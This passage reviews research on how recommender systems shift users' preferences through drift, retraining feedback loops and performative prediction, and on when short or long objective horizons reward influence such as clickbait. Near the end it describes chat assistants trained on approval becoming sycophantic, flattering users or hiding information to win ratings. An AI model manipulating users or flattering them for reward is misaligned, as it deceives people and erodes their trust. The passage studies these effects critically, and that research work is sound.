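- the five items that currently interest her most, with perfect knowledge of her interests;
- the five items with the largest built-in response to a click, which they describe as maximising long-term engagement;
- two bandit algorithms that learn from clicks;
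- five items at random.

The second method, which was meant to maximise long-term engagement, moved her interests fastest. The greedy method was slower, but it still quickly narrowed her feed to a handful of items she had come to love. The two bandits were slower still, and random display was much slower than the rest.

This is probably not a clean comparison of short and long horizons. The supposed long-term maximiser also drove some of the user's interests strongly negative, and users rarely click on things they detest, so it is doubtful that it maximised engagement. The paper also claims that interest in every item goes to infinity. But the simulation drew each item's response to a click from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items a click reduced interest. Interest in those items tends to return towards the middle, and the strong theorem doesn't apply to them. Neither point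 affects the result that greedy choice caused a large drift, because the greedy system settles on items whose appeal grows with clicks.

Perfect knowledge of the user made the problem worse, but adding a little random error to the greedy system's estimates also sped up the drift. The errors occasionally led the system to recommend items whose appeal grew faster than that of the user's initial favourites, and it then kept recommending those items. Larger errors slowed the drift.

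The surest remedy in the model is to limit how often the site shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Showing items at random stopped the drift even when the catalogue grew at a slowing rate, but the greedy system's users kept drifting at every growth rate the team tried. A news site has new stories every day, but the model's "items" can also be whole categories, which a site adds less often.

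### Why a rough match is good enough

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in one item doesn't affect her interest in another. Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* drops that assumption by treating users and items as directions in a space of features. Under its rule, called *biased assimilation*, content that a user likes pulls her taste towards it, in proportion to how much she likes it, and content she dislikes pushes her taste away.

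Write p for her taste and q for the item, both as vectors of length 1. Her liking for the item is p · q, the cosine of the angle between them. After she sees it, her new taste points in the direction of

p + η(p · q)q

where η sets how easily she changes. The new vector is then scaled back to length 1.

If the site shows her the same item repeatedly, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between her taste and the item by 1 + η. Suppose η is 0.1 and the item starts 60 degrees away from her taste, so her liking for it is 0.5. After ten showings her liking is 0.83, and after twenty it is 0.97. If the angle had started at more than 90 degrees, her taste would have moved towards the item's exact opposite.

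So the site can pick almost anything she mildly likes, show it forever, and eventually get near-perfect ratings. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the *regret*, the total shortfall from a perfect match, never exceeds a fixed amount, however long she stays. In the example it is about 4.5, less than the value of five perfect recommendations. They point out that a system can do well by this measure while learning very little about its users, because it changes their preferences to fit its content.

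A greedy recommender would choose the item closest to each user's taste, which keeps the individual changes fairly small, but the population still loses variety. If a thousand listeners with slightly different tastes share a catalogue of fifty records, and each hears only the nearest record, they end up with at most fifty tastes between them. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. Earlier work on the same rule found that when everyone sees the same content, the population can instead polarise, gathering at two opposite poles. Personalisation therefore produces many small clusters in place of two large groups.

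Recommending the nearest item can shift a user's taste. Suppose a listener's taste lies exactly halfway between two records, 30 degrees from each, so she likes both equally, at 0.87. A greedy system plays one of them, and her taste moves slightly towards it, which makes it the better match. The system then never plays the other record, and her taste moves the whole 30 degrees to the first.

If the site instead plays each record half the time, the two pulls roughly cancel and her taste stays near the middle. However, her liking stays near 0.87 and never approaches 1. Dean and Morgenstern generalise this by choosing a random mix of items that balances around the user's original taste. Their guarantee holds only if the site knows that taste, the catalogue contains suitable items around it, and users become less impressionable over time.

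*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for a system like matrix factorisation, a common method that predicts ratings by giving each user and item a vector. In the model, as summarised in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), users' preferences gradually shift towards the recommended items. Engagement rises, but preferences become less diverse and echo chambers emerge. According to *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022), Kalimeris and colleagues propose learning a stable point at which recommendations no longer change users' preferences, but their method works only for matrix factorisation.

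### Opinions with an anchor

In the two-topic model, nothing pulls the user back to what she liked before. Real people have upbringings, friends and long-held convictions that could hold their views in place. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) includes an influence of this kind.

In the model, a user has an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single issue, and each news article is either wholly for (+1) or wholly against (−1). Her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion (called her "prejudice"), her current opinion, and the position of the article the recommender has just offered her. The chance that she clicks is ½ + ½ × opinion × article position, so a user with an opinion of 0.6 clicks on 80 per cent of articles in favour and 20 per cent of those against.

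To maximise clicks, the site tracks how often she has clicked on each kind of article when offered it. It usually offers the kind with the higher click rate, and offers the other kind with a small probability ε. It has no model of how her opinion changes.

In one of their simulations, the weights are 0.15 on prejudice, 0.70 on the current opinion and 0.15 on the new article. The user starts at 0.30, mildly in favour, and ε is 0.05. Their formulas give the following long-run averages:

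| What the site mostly shows | Her opinion | Share of articles she clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in favour | 0.60 | 77% |
| Articles against | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| Equal numbers of each, at random | 0.15 | 50% |

If the site settles on favourable articles, her opinion doubles and stays there. Her prejudice keeps pulling it back, so it doesn't reach the end of the scale. By Jiang and colleagues' definition her opinion isn't degenerate, even though it has moved a long way. The random feed also changes her opinion, because balanced news weakens a view that wasn't balanced to begin with. The induced shift is therefore 0.45 against a random feed, but the change from where she started is only 0.30.

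The site can also turn her against her original view. It begins by offering one article of each kind. If she happens to click on the unfavourable one and skip the other, the unfavourable kind has the better record, so the site offers more of it. Her opinion then falls below zero, where she does prefer unfavourable articles, and her later clicks make the site's early mistake look correct. Some of the simulated users followed this path.

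This second outcome is especially useful for separating shifts from incentives, since the site gets fewer clicks from her at −0.30 than it would have at 0.60. A planner with a good model of her opinions would have steered her the other way, but the greedy site reversed her opinion because of an early accident. Only a strong enough prejudice rules this out. With these weights, a user who starts beyond 0.9 in either direction should end up with mostly articles she agrees with.

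More randomness reduces the shift but also lowers the click rate. If the site raises ε from 0.05 to 0.25, the opinion of the user who sees mostly favourable articles settles at 0.40 instead of 0.60. Her click rate falls from 77 to 60 per cent, which eliminates most of the site's gain over a random feed. Lankireddy and colleagues mathematically analyse a contextual bandit whose users are drawn towards its recommendations, and likewise find that algorithms which explore less and exploit more can polarise preferences. Exploration is independent of the length of the horizon, so two equally myopic systems can have quite different effects on preferences.

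Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline influences the user whether or not she clicks on it. They chose this assumption to be cautious, because if only the articles she clicked on could influence her, her habit of clicking on what she agrees with would add to the bias. Under their assumption, a balanced feed has a balanced effect, so any extra shift comes from the recommendations. A more serious limitation is that only her prejudice and the site affect her opinion. Friends don't influence her, and the site doesn't use data from other users.

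### Does exposure make people like things more?

These results depend on how users react, and particularly on the assumption that seeing or enjoying something makes them like it more. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) compares this assumption with two others from psychology.

They first consider *mere exposure*, the tendency to like what is familiar. In their model, as in the two-topic model, the user's preference vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever she sees. In their simulations, a greedy recommender moved the user's preferences all the way to the item it kept showing. When the recommender usually but not always chose high-scoring items, her preferences kept moving around the catalogue.

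Psychologists have studied mere exposure for decades, and one review covered about 200 studies. Much of this research uses meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. In an experiment closer to advertising, participants saw pictures of made-up products with different proportions and rated how attractive those proportions were. Each extra exposure added about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points.

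As a rough conversion, for someone in the middle of the scale, three points from the top, these increases correspond to h of about 0.07 and 0.01. At h = 0.01, the greedy system in the two-topic model moves the user from 0.55 to only 0.63 in 20 steps, and needs about 200 steps to bring her near 0.94. An effect this slow still adds up for someone who opens an app every day if it continues at the same rate, but experiments with a few exposures can't establish that it does.

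The second effect, *hedonic adaptation*, is the tendency of enjoyment to return to a baseline. If it were the only process, the user would return to her baseline whatever the site showed her. Combined with mere exposure, it acts much like the prejudice in Rossi and colleagues' model. Suppose the two-topic user is also pulled back towards 0.55 at every step. If this pull is a tenth as strong as the effect of exposure, the greedy system still takes her to 0.96. If the two are equally strong, she stops at about 0.78. This pull limits the drift but doesn't cancel it while the recommendations continue.

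The third is *operant conditioning*, in which people do more of what went better than they expected and less of what disappointed them. Here a greedy recommender produces a cycle. The user enjoys an item, likes it more, and sees it again. Her expectations rise until the item no longer surprises her, and then a slightly disappointing experience turns her against it. The system keeps showing it, because it is still the best match, until she has almost no preferences left. Eventually her expectations fall far enough for something else to surprise her, and the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in the psychological literature, and say the pattern may be a weakness of their formula.

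They also argue that a prediction of unlimited interest, as in Jiang and colleagues' model, is implausible and is a reason to doubt the rule that produced it. Jiang and colleagues can partly answer this, because they show in an appendix that the same results hold on a bounded scale. But the user's interest still moves towards the extreme end of that scale, and people who click on only one kind of content must be rare. The same critics object that in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, the site's *estimate* of a user's preferences directly changes her real preferences. A person reacts to what she sees, which need not match the site's estimate.

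### When people get bored

Boredom could reverse the effect of greedy choice. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that people enjoy a song less when they hear it repeatedly, and enjoy it more again after a break. The paper models each item as having a base value and a level of satiation. Each showing adds to the satiation, which lowers the item's value, and a fixed share of the satiation wears off at each step.

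Suppose the two topics have base values of 0.55 and 0.45, and that showing a topic lowers its value by 0.2 at the next step, with the loss halving at each step after that. A greedy system shows A first. A's value is then 0.35 and B's is 0.45, so it shows B. By the third step A has recovered to 0.45 and B has dropped to 0.25, so it shows A again, and it keeps alternating. The system that made the user obsessed with A in the first model now gives her a balanced feed, with the same objective and horizon.

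Leqi and colleagues prove that if all the items have the same base value and the same pattern of satiation, the greedy system cycles through them and no planner can do better. With different items, planning can help. For example, a favourite song might be worth 1 when fresh and a dull one 0.25, with neither played before. Each play of the favourite lowers its value by 0.5 at the next step, and half of the remaining loss wears off with each step after that. Over three steps, the greedy system plays the favourite twice, earning 1 and 0.5, and then earns 0.25 from either song, for a total of 1.75. A planner plays the dull song second and earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2.

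Like Diana's personal trainer, the planner influences the user for the sake of a later reward, and the user might well welcome that influence. Here the longer horizon also gives the user more variety, contrary to the common view that planning narrows people's tastes and myopia leaves them unchanged.

Someone can tire of a song within an afternoon and still grow more attached to its genre over a year. The satiation studies that Curmei and colleagues cite mostly cover seconds or minutes. In one, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. In a longer one, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. These results are good evidence that a playlist needs variety, but they don't show whether a year of recommendations narrows the listener's tastes.

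A site that relieves short-term boredom could also hide a long-term shift in taste. For example, it could rotate through twenty songs so that none becomes tiresome, but choose all twenty from one genre. Curmei and colleagues simulated a related case, a recommender that shows users only items in the direction their tastes have just moved. When the simulated tastes could change, this recommender beat a standard rule on both engagement and the diversity of what users consumed, because it kept moving their tastes. So a varied viewing history doesn't prove that a recommender has left the viewer's preferences alone.

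The rival accounts make different predictions. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady while the content she sees changes, but under operant conditioning they should swing up and down. Curmei and colleagues suggest testing such predictions on data from deployed recommenders, but they didn't do so themselves. They also note that audits of real systems have not found the strong extremism or polarisation that many theoretical models imply. This could mean that real tastes are more firmly anchored than the models assume, or that boredom and outside influences offset much of the drift. The audit results are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the two-topic model, in which twenty recommendations are enough to turn a slight preference into an overwhelming one.

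## What happens when the recommender retrains on behaviour it has shaped?

Several of the models above assume that the recommender knows exactly what its users like. A real recommender has to estimate this from clicks, which are mostly on items it showed them, and engineers then retrain it on those clicks. Many of these recommenders are built as if a user's tastes were fixed, so any change in her clicks is treated as better information about what she liked all along.

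Recommendations can therefore change the system's estimate of a user's tastes even if those tastes stay the same. Suppose a reader likes politics and sport equally and clicks on half of whatever she sees. After a few chance clicks on politics early on, the site shows her nine politics stories for every sports story. Her log then contains nine politics clicks for every sports click, and a model that only counts clicks will estimate that she strongly prefers politics. If seeing so much politics also makes her like it more, as in the two-topic model, her tastes will gradually move towards that mistaken estimate.

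Lankireddy and colleagues distinguish two feedback loops, one through the training data and one through the user's tastes. The data loop can distort recommendations even if nobody's tastes change.

### When only the data change

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the data loop alone. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. An item's *utility* to a user, the benefit she would get from it, never changed, so the recommender couldn't shift anyone's tastes.

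The recommender could still change what people chose. Each user took one item per step, and her choice depended on how much she expected to like it and how high it was on her list. The item at rank n was weighted by n^−0.8, so the tenth item had about a sixth of the first item's weight. A user would therefore choose a top-ranked item with an expected value of 0.2 over a tenth-ranked item with an expected value of 1.

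The team tested four common methods: recommending what is popular, matching items' attributes to a user's history, drawing on the user's social contacts, and matrix factorisation. None of them plans ahead. For comparison, the team added random recommendations and an "ideal" system that was given every user's true utilities. In one version, they trained each method once, after 50 steps, and observed the results for another 50. In the other, they started training after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90 on all the data collected so far.

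To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the person the system rated most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and share five, the score is 5/15, or about 0.33. Similar people should choose some of the same items, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under ideal recommendations.

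With a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more similar than ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made behaviour more similar than it needed to be, and the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in utility. This also happened among randomly paired users. Recommending popular items had the largest effect on those pairs, and recommending by matching attributes had the smallest.

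Users who got less utility generally behaved more like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop pushes some people into worse choices, particularly those with unusual tastes. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since a model that represents someone poorly could separately cause both the lower utility and the greater similarity. Still, the simulation is a clear case in which a recommender may leave people worse off without changing their preferences.

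Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. Men made up 72 per cent of the users and gave 75 per cent of the ratings. The team ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films, one relied on users with similar ratings, and the third, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), learned a vector for each user and each film. In each round, the team trained the algorithm, recommended a list of films to each user, simulated which film the user would pick, and added a simulated rating of that film to the data.

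They also give a short argument for why popular films should become more dominant. Suppose the recommended films are more popular than those in the existing data by an average of g. Adding K ratings of such films to N existing ratings raises the average popularity in the data by

gK/(N + K)

If each user adds one film, K is 6,040 and N is about a million, so the average rises by 0.6 per cent of g in the first round. The next round starts from data that lean slightly more towards popular films. The argument assumes that recommended films are always more popular, on average, than those in the data, so it explains how an existing bias grows but not where it comes from.

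In the simulation, the average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms, most steeply with BPR, and the lists covered fewer of the available films. The mix of genres in people's records moved away from its starting point, and men's and women's records became more alike. Women's records changed more than men's, moving towards the original mix for the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings.

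Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men's larger share of the ratings. But part of the difference may arise because women started with fewer ratings each (about 144, compared with about 174 for men), so 20 extra films make up a larger part of a typical woman's record.

The team states that the system's representation of people's tastes changes but their intrinsic tastes do not. The simulated users choose films purely by their position on the list. A real viewer who dislikes action films would often skip one even at the top, which would give the algorithm some evidence that it had misjudged them. The simulation therefore probably overstates how quickly the system's records drift, and it can't show whether anyone enjoyed the films less.

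### Predictions that help make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a more general theory of retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They list recommendations that shape preferences as another example.

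Let m stand for the settings of a model. The *distribution map* D(m) gives the data that will result if the site uses model m. The *loss* measures how far a model's predictions are from the outcomes. Retraining chooses the model that best fits the data that the previous model produced:

mₜ₊₁ = the m with the lowest average loss on D(mₜ)

Retraining scores each candidate m on existing data, so the score doesn't depend on how m would change people's later behaviour. In this respect, retraining is like setting γ to zero.

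A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss once the site had deployed that other model and people had reacted to it. Finding an optimal model requires accounting for how each candidate would change the data.

One of their examples, about a biased coin, shows the difference when adapted to a news site. Half the stories are about celebrities and half are about politics. The model predicts that readers will click on a celebrity story with probability 0.5 + m and on a politics story with probability 0.5 − m. The actual probabilities are

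celebrity: 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3m

politics: 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3m

Without the site's influence, readers would click on 60 per cent of celebrity stories. For every ten points the site's prediction is above 50 per cent, the actual click rate rises three points, perhaps because the site gives high-scoring stories bigger headlines.

Suppose the site starts with m = 0, which predicts 50 per cent for everything. Readers click on 60 per cent of celebrity stories, so retraining sets m to 0.1. The higher prediction raises the click rate to 63 per cent, so the next model has m = 0.13, and the one after has m = 0.139. The changes get smaller, and m settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. The optimal model has m = 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

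| Model | Predicted clicks on celebrity stories | Actual clicks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retrained model | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable model | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal model | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but only because the site's influence has raised the click rate by 4.3 points. An engineer who checked the predictions against the clicks would find nothing wrong. More retraining wouldn't help, because the site has no baseline click rate without its own influence.

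The optimal model's prediction is 7.5 points too high, yet its average error is the lowest of the three. Its inflated prediction makes readers' behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. This is essentially Russell's worry about systems that make people more predictable. Ordinary retraining does not tend towards this strategy, although an outer loop could find it. In this example, the myopic procedure shifts behaviour a little over half as much as the optimal model.

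Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c.
- The loss is *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes by no more than β times any change in the model or the data.
- People don't react too strongly. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most κ units, where κ is less than c/β.

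The earth mover's distance measures how far the data move. It is the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under these conditions, each retraining reduces the model's distance from the stable model to at most κβ/c of its previous value. In the news example, each retraining leaves 30 per cent of that distance.

If any condition fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose listeners play a song only when the site predicts that they probably won't. If the site predicts that they will, nobody plays the song, so the retrained model predicts that they won't. Then everybody plays it, and the predictions keep switching between the two extremes.

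The same paper also proves that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data is too sensitive. This is reassuring for accuracy but less so for users, because their behaviour under either model may be far from what it would have been without the recommender.

The theory covers only the data, so it applies whether readers' tastes have changed or bigger headlines have simply drawn more clicks. It also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the site uses it, which is doubtful for a reader whose tastes have already drifted for a year.

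Later work relaxes some of these limits. A survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a version in which a model's effects develop over time, and retraining still converges if people's reactions are weak enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that algorithms with low *regret*, meaning they do nearly as well over time as the best single model in hindsight, tend towards stability without further conditions. Standard learning algorithms would therefore tend towards stability in many more settings than earlier proofs covered. If so, self-confirming predictions are probably a common result of ordinary retraining.

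### When the system and the user both change

Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a contextual bandit model in which both loops run at once. The bandit treats its users' tastes as fixed, although they change.

Write u for a user's preferences and û for the system's estimate of them, which it fits to all her past responses. The system shows item k, with features xₖ, with a probability proportional to

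e^(a xₖ · û)

The number a controls how strongly the system favours the items it predicts she will like, and the system is myopic whatever the value of a. At a = 0, it recommends at random, which is pure exploration. When a is very large, it nearly always recommends her estimated favourite, which is close to pure exploitation.

As in the two-topic model, each recommendation moves her preferences part of the way towards the item, but here the moves become smaller over time, on the grounds that early experiences shape people's tastes most. In the long run the randomness averages out, and the process follows three equations:

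rate of change of û = M(u − û)

rate of change of q = π(û) − q

rate of change of u = ρ(x̄(û) − u)

Here π(û) is the current mix of recommendations, q is the mix over the whole history, and x̄(û) is the average item in the current mix. M is a matrix that corrects for differences between the two mixes, and ρ is how fast her tastes change relative to the system's estimate. The estimate follows her tastes, which in turn shift toward what the system recommends.

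Her tastes and the system's estimate of them stop changing when û = u and u = x̄(u), that is, when the estimate is correct and her tastes match the average of what the site shows her. So the system can learn what she likes even though it wrongly assumes her tastes are fixed, but it has partly shaped the tastes it learns. The possible end points don't depend on ρ, so making the system learn faster doesn't remove any of them.

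The two-topic user shows why exploitation polarises people. Let p be her taste for topic A, starting at 0.55, and suppose the system has estimated it correctly. With a = 1, the system shows her A about 52.5 per cent of the time. This is less than p, so p falls and eventually settles at 0.5. With a = 3, it shows her A about 57.4 per cent of the time, so p rises and settles at about 0.93. A user who starts at 0.45 with a = 3 ends up at about 0.07.

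The change happens at a = 2. Below that value, the recommendations are always more balanced than the user's tastes, so they pull everyone towards the middle. Above it, they exaggerate small differences between users. The paper proves more generally that there is only one possible end point when a is small enough.

(It also claims that all the end points are stable, but the proof leaves out how recommendations respond to changes in the estimate. In this example with a = 3, an even split is also a possible end point, but the slightest preference for either topic would grow.)

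The switch can be abrupt. In one of their calculations with three items, users with three different starting tastes all ended up with the same preferences at a = 7 but with different preferences at a = 8.

More exploration reduces polarisation, but it doesn't preserve people's tastes. With a = 1, someone who starts with a strong preference for A (0.9) also ends up at 0.5. In the earlier news model, her "prejudice" anchored her to her original tastes, but nothing does so in this model. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the subject, describes bandit algorithms as breaking the feedback loop by adding some guided randomness. This can help with the data loop, since the system may collect data showing that it has underrated something, but the recommendations can still change what the user likes.

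### How one user's data can change another's tastes

Lankireddy and colleagues also extend their model to many users who share one recommender. The recommender has a short numerical description of each user and applies what it learns from one person to others with similar descriptions. In one simulation, the first user's description was (1, 0) and the second's was (0, 1). The third user's tastes ended up the same as the first user's when her description was (0.9, 0.1), and the same as the second user's when it was (0.1, 0.9).

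The recommendations also depend on how often each user visits. In another simulation, the third user's description was (0.99, 0.01), almost identical to the first user's. When she accounted for 2 per cent of visits, the system gave her much the same recommendations as the first user. At 49 per cent, it had enough data to tell them apart, and their tastes developed differently. An occasional visitor's tastes may therefore drift towards those of regular users with similar descriptions.

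The paper gives two conditions under which the system can still learn everyone's preferences correctly. The first is that each description contains as many numbers as there are users and no description is a combination of the others, which is impractical for a large site. The second is easier to meet because the site only has to include the number 1 in every description. But this condition guarantees only that a correct end point exists, and in the one identified by the proof, all users have identical tastes.

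A simulation of 100 users with different starting tastes had a similar outcome. About 70 of them came to prefer the same item when the descriptions were random, and all 100 did when the descriptions met the easier condition. According to the paper, this probably happened because the system couldn't personalise its recommendations for so many people, and their tastes became easier to learn as they became more alike.

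## When does a one-step objective itself reward influence?

In the models of drift and retraining, a myopic system changes its users but doesn't choose items in order to change them. A one-step objective can, however, reward influence if an item changes a user's state *before* the site records the reward. The causal argument for myopia depends on her state changing only after she has responded to the recommendation. If it changes earlier, the whole path from recommendation to user to reward fits inside one step, and setting γ to zero doesn't remove it.

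Headlines often work like this. A reader sees a headline promising a scandal at the town hall, expects a good story, and clicks because she expects one:

headline → what she expects → click → reward

### Influence inside a single step

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies Everitt and colleagues' path criterion for instrumental control incentives to a system that makes a single decision. Its simplest diagram places two parts of the world between one decision and one reward, and the system has an incentive to control both parts.

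A path from the system's action to its reward makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. The full test is whether the reward would differ if something along that path behaved as though the system had acted differently. Suppose a reader clicks on a lurid headline 80 per cent of the time, but would click on it only 40 per cent of the time if her expectations were those a plain headline would have given her. A one-step system then has an incentive to control her expectations by misleading her about the story. It has no incentive to damage or protect her trust in the site next week, because changing that trust would leave tonight's chance of a click at 80 per cent.

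This difference matters because training searches for whatever raises the reward. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily do harm through it, and *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A puzzle box is their example of something that is both, because it opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. If a site can choose among a thousand headlines, training will tend to find the ones that raise her expectations most, whether or not the story lives up to them. It won't search for the headlines that damage her trust most, but her trust is probably not stable, because repeated disappointment will damage it anyway.

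Even with a horizon of one item, how much influence the objective can reward depends on when the site records the reward. A site that counts clicks can gain only from what the viewer sees before she clicks, such as the headline and the picture. A site that counts minutes watched can also gain from the video itself, because the opening may leave her anxious or curious enough to keep watching. If the site asks for a rating at the end, any effect the video has had on her by then can change the reward.

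### Clickbait and lost trust

Carroll, Foote and colleagues use clickbait as their main example of influence that is rewarded at a horizon of one. In their model, the site shows either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first, but the reader becomes disillusioned with the site's recommendations and then responds less to them.

Made-up click rates show how this works. Suppose the reader visits once a day, clickbait leaves her disillusioned the next day, and a day of ordinary news restores her trust.

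| Reader's state | Chance she clicks on news | Chance she clicks on clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 80% |
| Disillusioned | 30% | 10% |

A one-step system shows the trusting reader clickbait, because 80 is more than 60. The next day it shows her news, because 30 is more than 10. By the third day she trusts the site again, so it goes back to clickbait. Over ten days it gets 5.5 clicks on average, while a site that showed only news would get 6. The system does as well as possible on each day and still ends up with fewer clicks. (The caption to the original example describes the one-step system as always choosing clickbait, but the paper's tables of best policies have it switch to news for a disillusioned reader.)

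Now suppose the system maximizes total clicks over today and tomorrow. Clickbait today and news tomorrow would get 1.1 clicks, but news today and clickbait tomorrow would get 1.4, so it shows news today. If it makes a new two-day plan each day, it shows news every day, because each plan puts off clickbait until the next day. But if training treats each pair of days as a separate episode, the system shows clickbait on the second day, because later clicks don't count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find the same difference in their version. With a discount factor γ on future clicks, showing news every day is best when γ is above two thirds.

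Planning ahead can take account only of harms that affect the reward, so it helps here only because the reader's lost trust reduces later clicks. If she still clicked on 45 per cent of news stories out of habit when disillusioned, alternating between clickbait and news would get a click on 62.5 per cent of days, compared with 60 per cent for news alone. No discount factor would then make the site give up clickbait.

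It also matters which version of the reader's preferences the site uses to score later steps. In the paper's comparison, a system that scores every step by her initial preferences shows clickbait throughout. Its scoring assumes she is still trusting, so her disillusionment never lowers the score.

### When the user judges the result afterwards

A site could try to discourage clickbait by asking the reader for her opinion after she reads the story. In the general version, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call *final reward*, the user scores everything from the state she ends up in. Using final reward changes which action is best at a horizon of one, both for the clickbait reader and for Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. The table treats the reader's click rates as scores out of 1.

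| Action | Score by the user's state beforehand | Score by the user's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Show the reader news | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Show the reader clickbait | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Leave Bob alone | 10 | 10 |
| Show Bob conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Asking for ratings afterwards protects the reader, because by then she is disillusioned and gives the clickbait a low score. But it makes things worse for Bob. His original score of −100 no longer counts, and the system receives a reward of 100 for converting him. When Bob scored each step as it happened, converting him was worthwhile for the system only from the third step. Now it is worthwhile at the first. An after-the-fact rating therefore discourages influence people come to regret, but rewards influence they come to approve of, even if they would have hated the idea beforehand.

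Asking beforehand can also reward influence. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If the assistant is scored by Derek's present ambition, encouraging him is an optimal policy at a horizon of one. If the horizon is longer and each step is scored by his preferences at that step, the unhappy poet's score of −10 a step also counts, and the best policy is to leave him alone. Looking further ahead removes the influence here, as it does with clickbait.

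Sometimes a one-step objective neither rewards nor penalizes influence. In a third example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The system can do nothing, or it can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three or four. At a horizon of one, all of these actions earn the same reward, so which one the system takes could depend on an accident of training.

Training chat assistants on immediate approval can cause the same problem as training on after-the-fact ratings. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer and the assistant is trained to produce responses that the model scores highly. Training usually counts only the next response, so Carroll, Foote and colleagues class RLHF as similar to a myopic objective if a step is one turn of the conversation.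 If a step is a single token (a word or part of one), the same training looks more like final reward. In either case, people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. If someone asks whether her business plan is sound, a response that praises her judgement might make her think better of both the plan and the assistant before she rates it. The paper suggests understanding sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, in this way, and also mentions an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways to win approval. An assistant could infer what a user believes and adapt its answer to please her without planning beyond that answer. The comparison is loose, though, partly because the people who rate responses in training are often not the people who later use the assistant.

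### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers have given conflicting advice about horizons. Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping systems myopic. Others pointed to one-step objectives that reward influence, or suggested that longer horizons could remove some incentives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

A short horizon can rule out slow influence, such as getting someone hooked on a game. It can also end before influence such as Bob's conversion has made up for the reward lost in achieving it. Neither effect helps against clickbait, which needs only one visit and is rewarded immediately.

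A longer horizon helps in a different way, by including the later losses from influence in the system's objective. Clickbait gains clicks at first but loses them later, and that loss counts against it only if the horizon is long enough to include it.

As the horizon grows, the researchers expect many kinds of influence to go from impossible, to possible but suboptimal, to optimal. Clickbait, by contrast, is optimal at short horizons and becomes suboptimal at longer ones.

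They also construct a case in which the option with the higher total reward switches each time the horizon grows by one step. Influencing the user earns 1 at every step. Leaving her alone earns a small amount at the first step, say 0.5, and then alternates between 2 and 0.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 steps | 3 | 2.5 |
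| 4 steps | 4 | 4.5 |

In one contrived example, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. The example's inventors don't expect to see anything like it in practice, but it shows that even for a single kind of influence, there may be no horizon beyond which the incentive is always present or always absent.

In practice, a site can usually influence users in many ways, and it may use one horizon for all of them. Suppose a site serves both Bob and the clickbait reader and uses the same discount factor for each. The site gains from converting Bob when γ is above 0.55, and from showing the reader clickbait when γ is below about 0.67. No discount factor therefore protects both users. At γ = 0.5 the site shows the reader clickbait, at γ = 0.8 it converts Bob, and at γ = 0.6 it does both.

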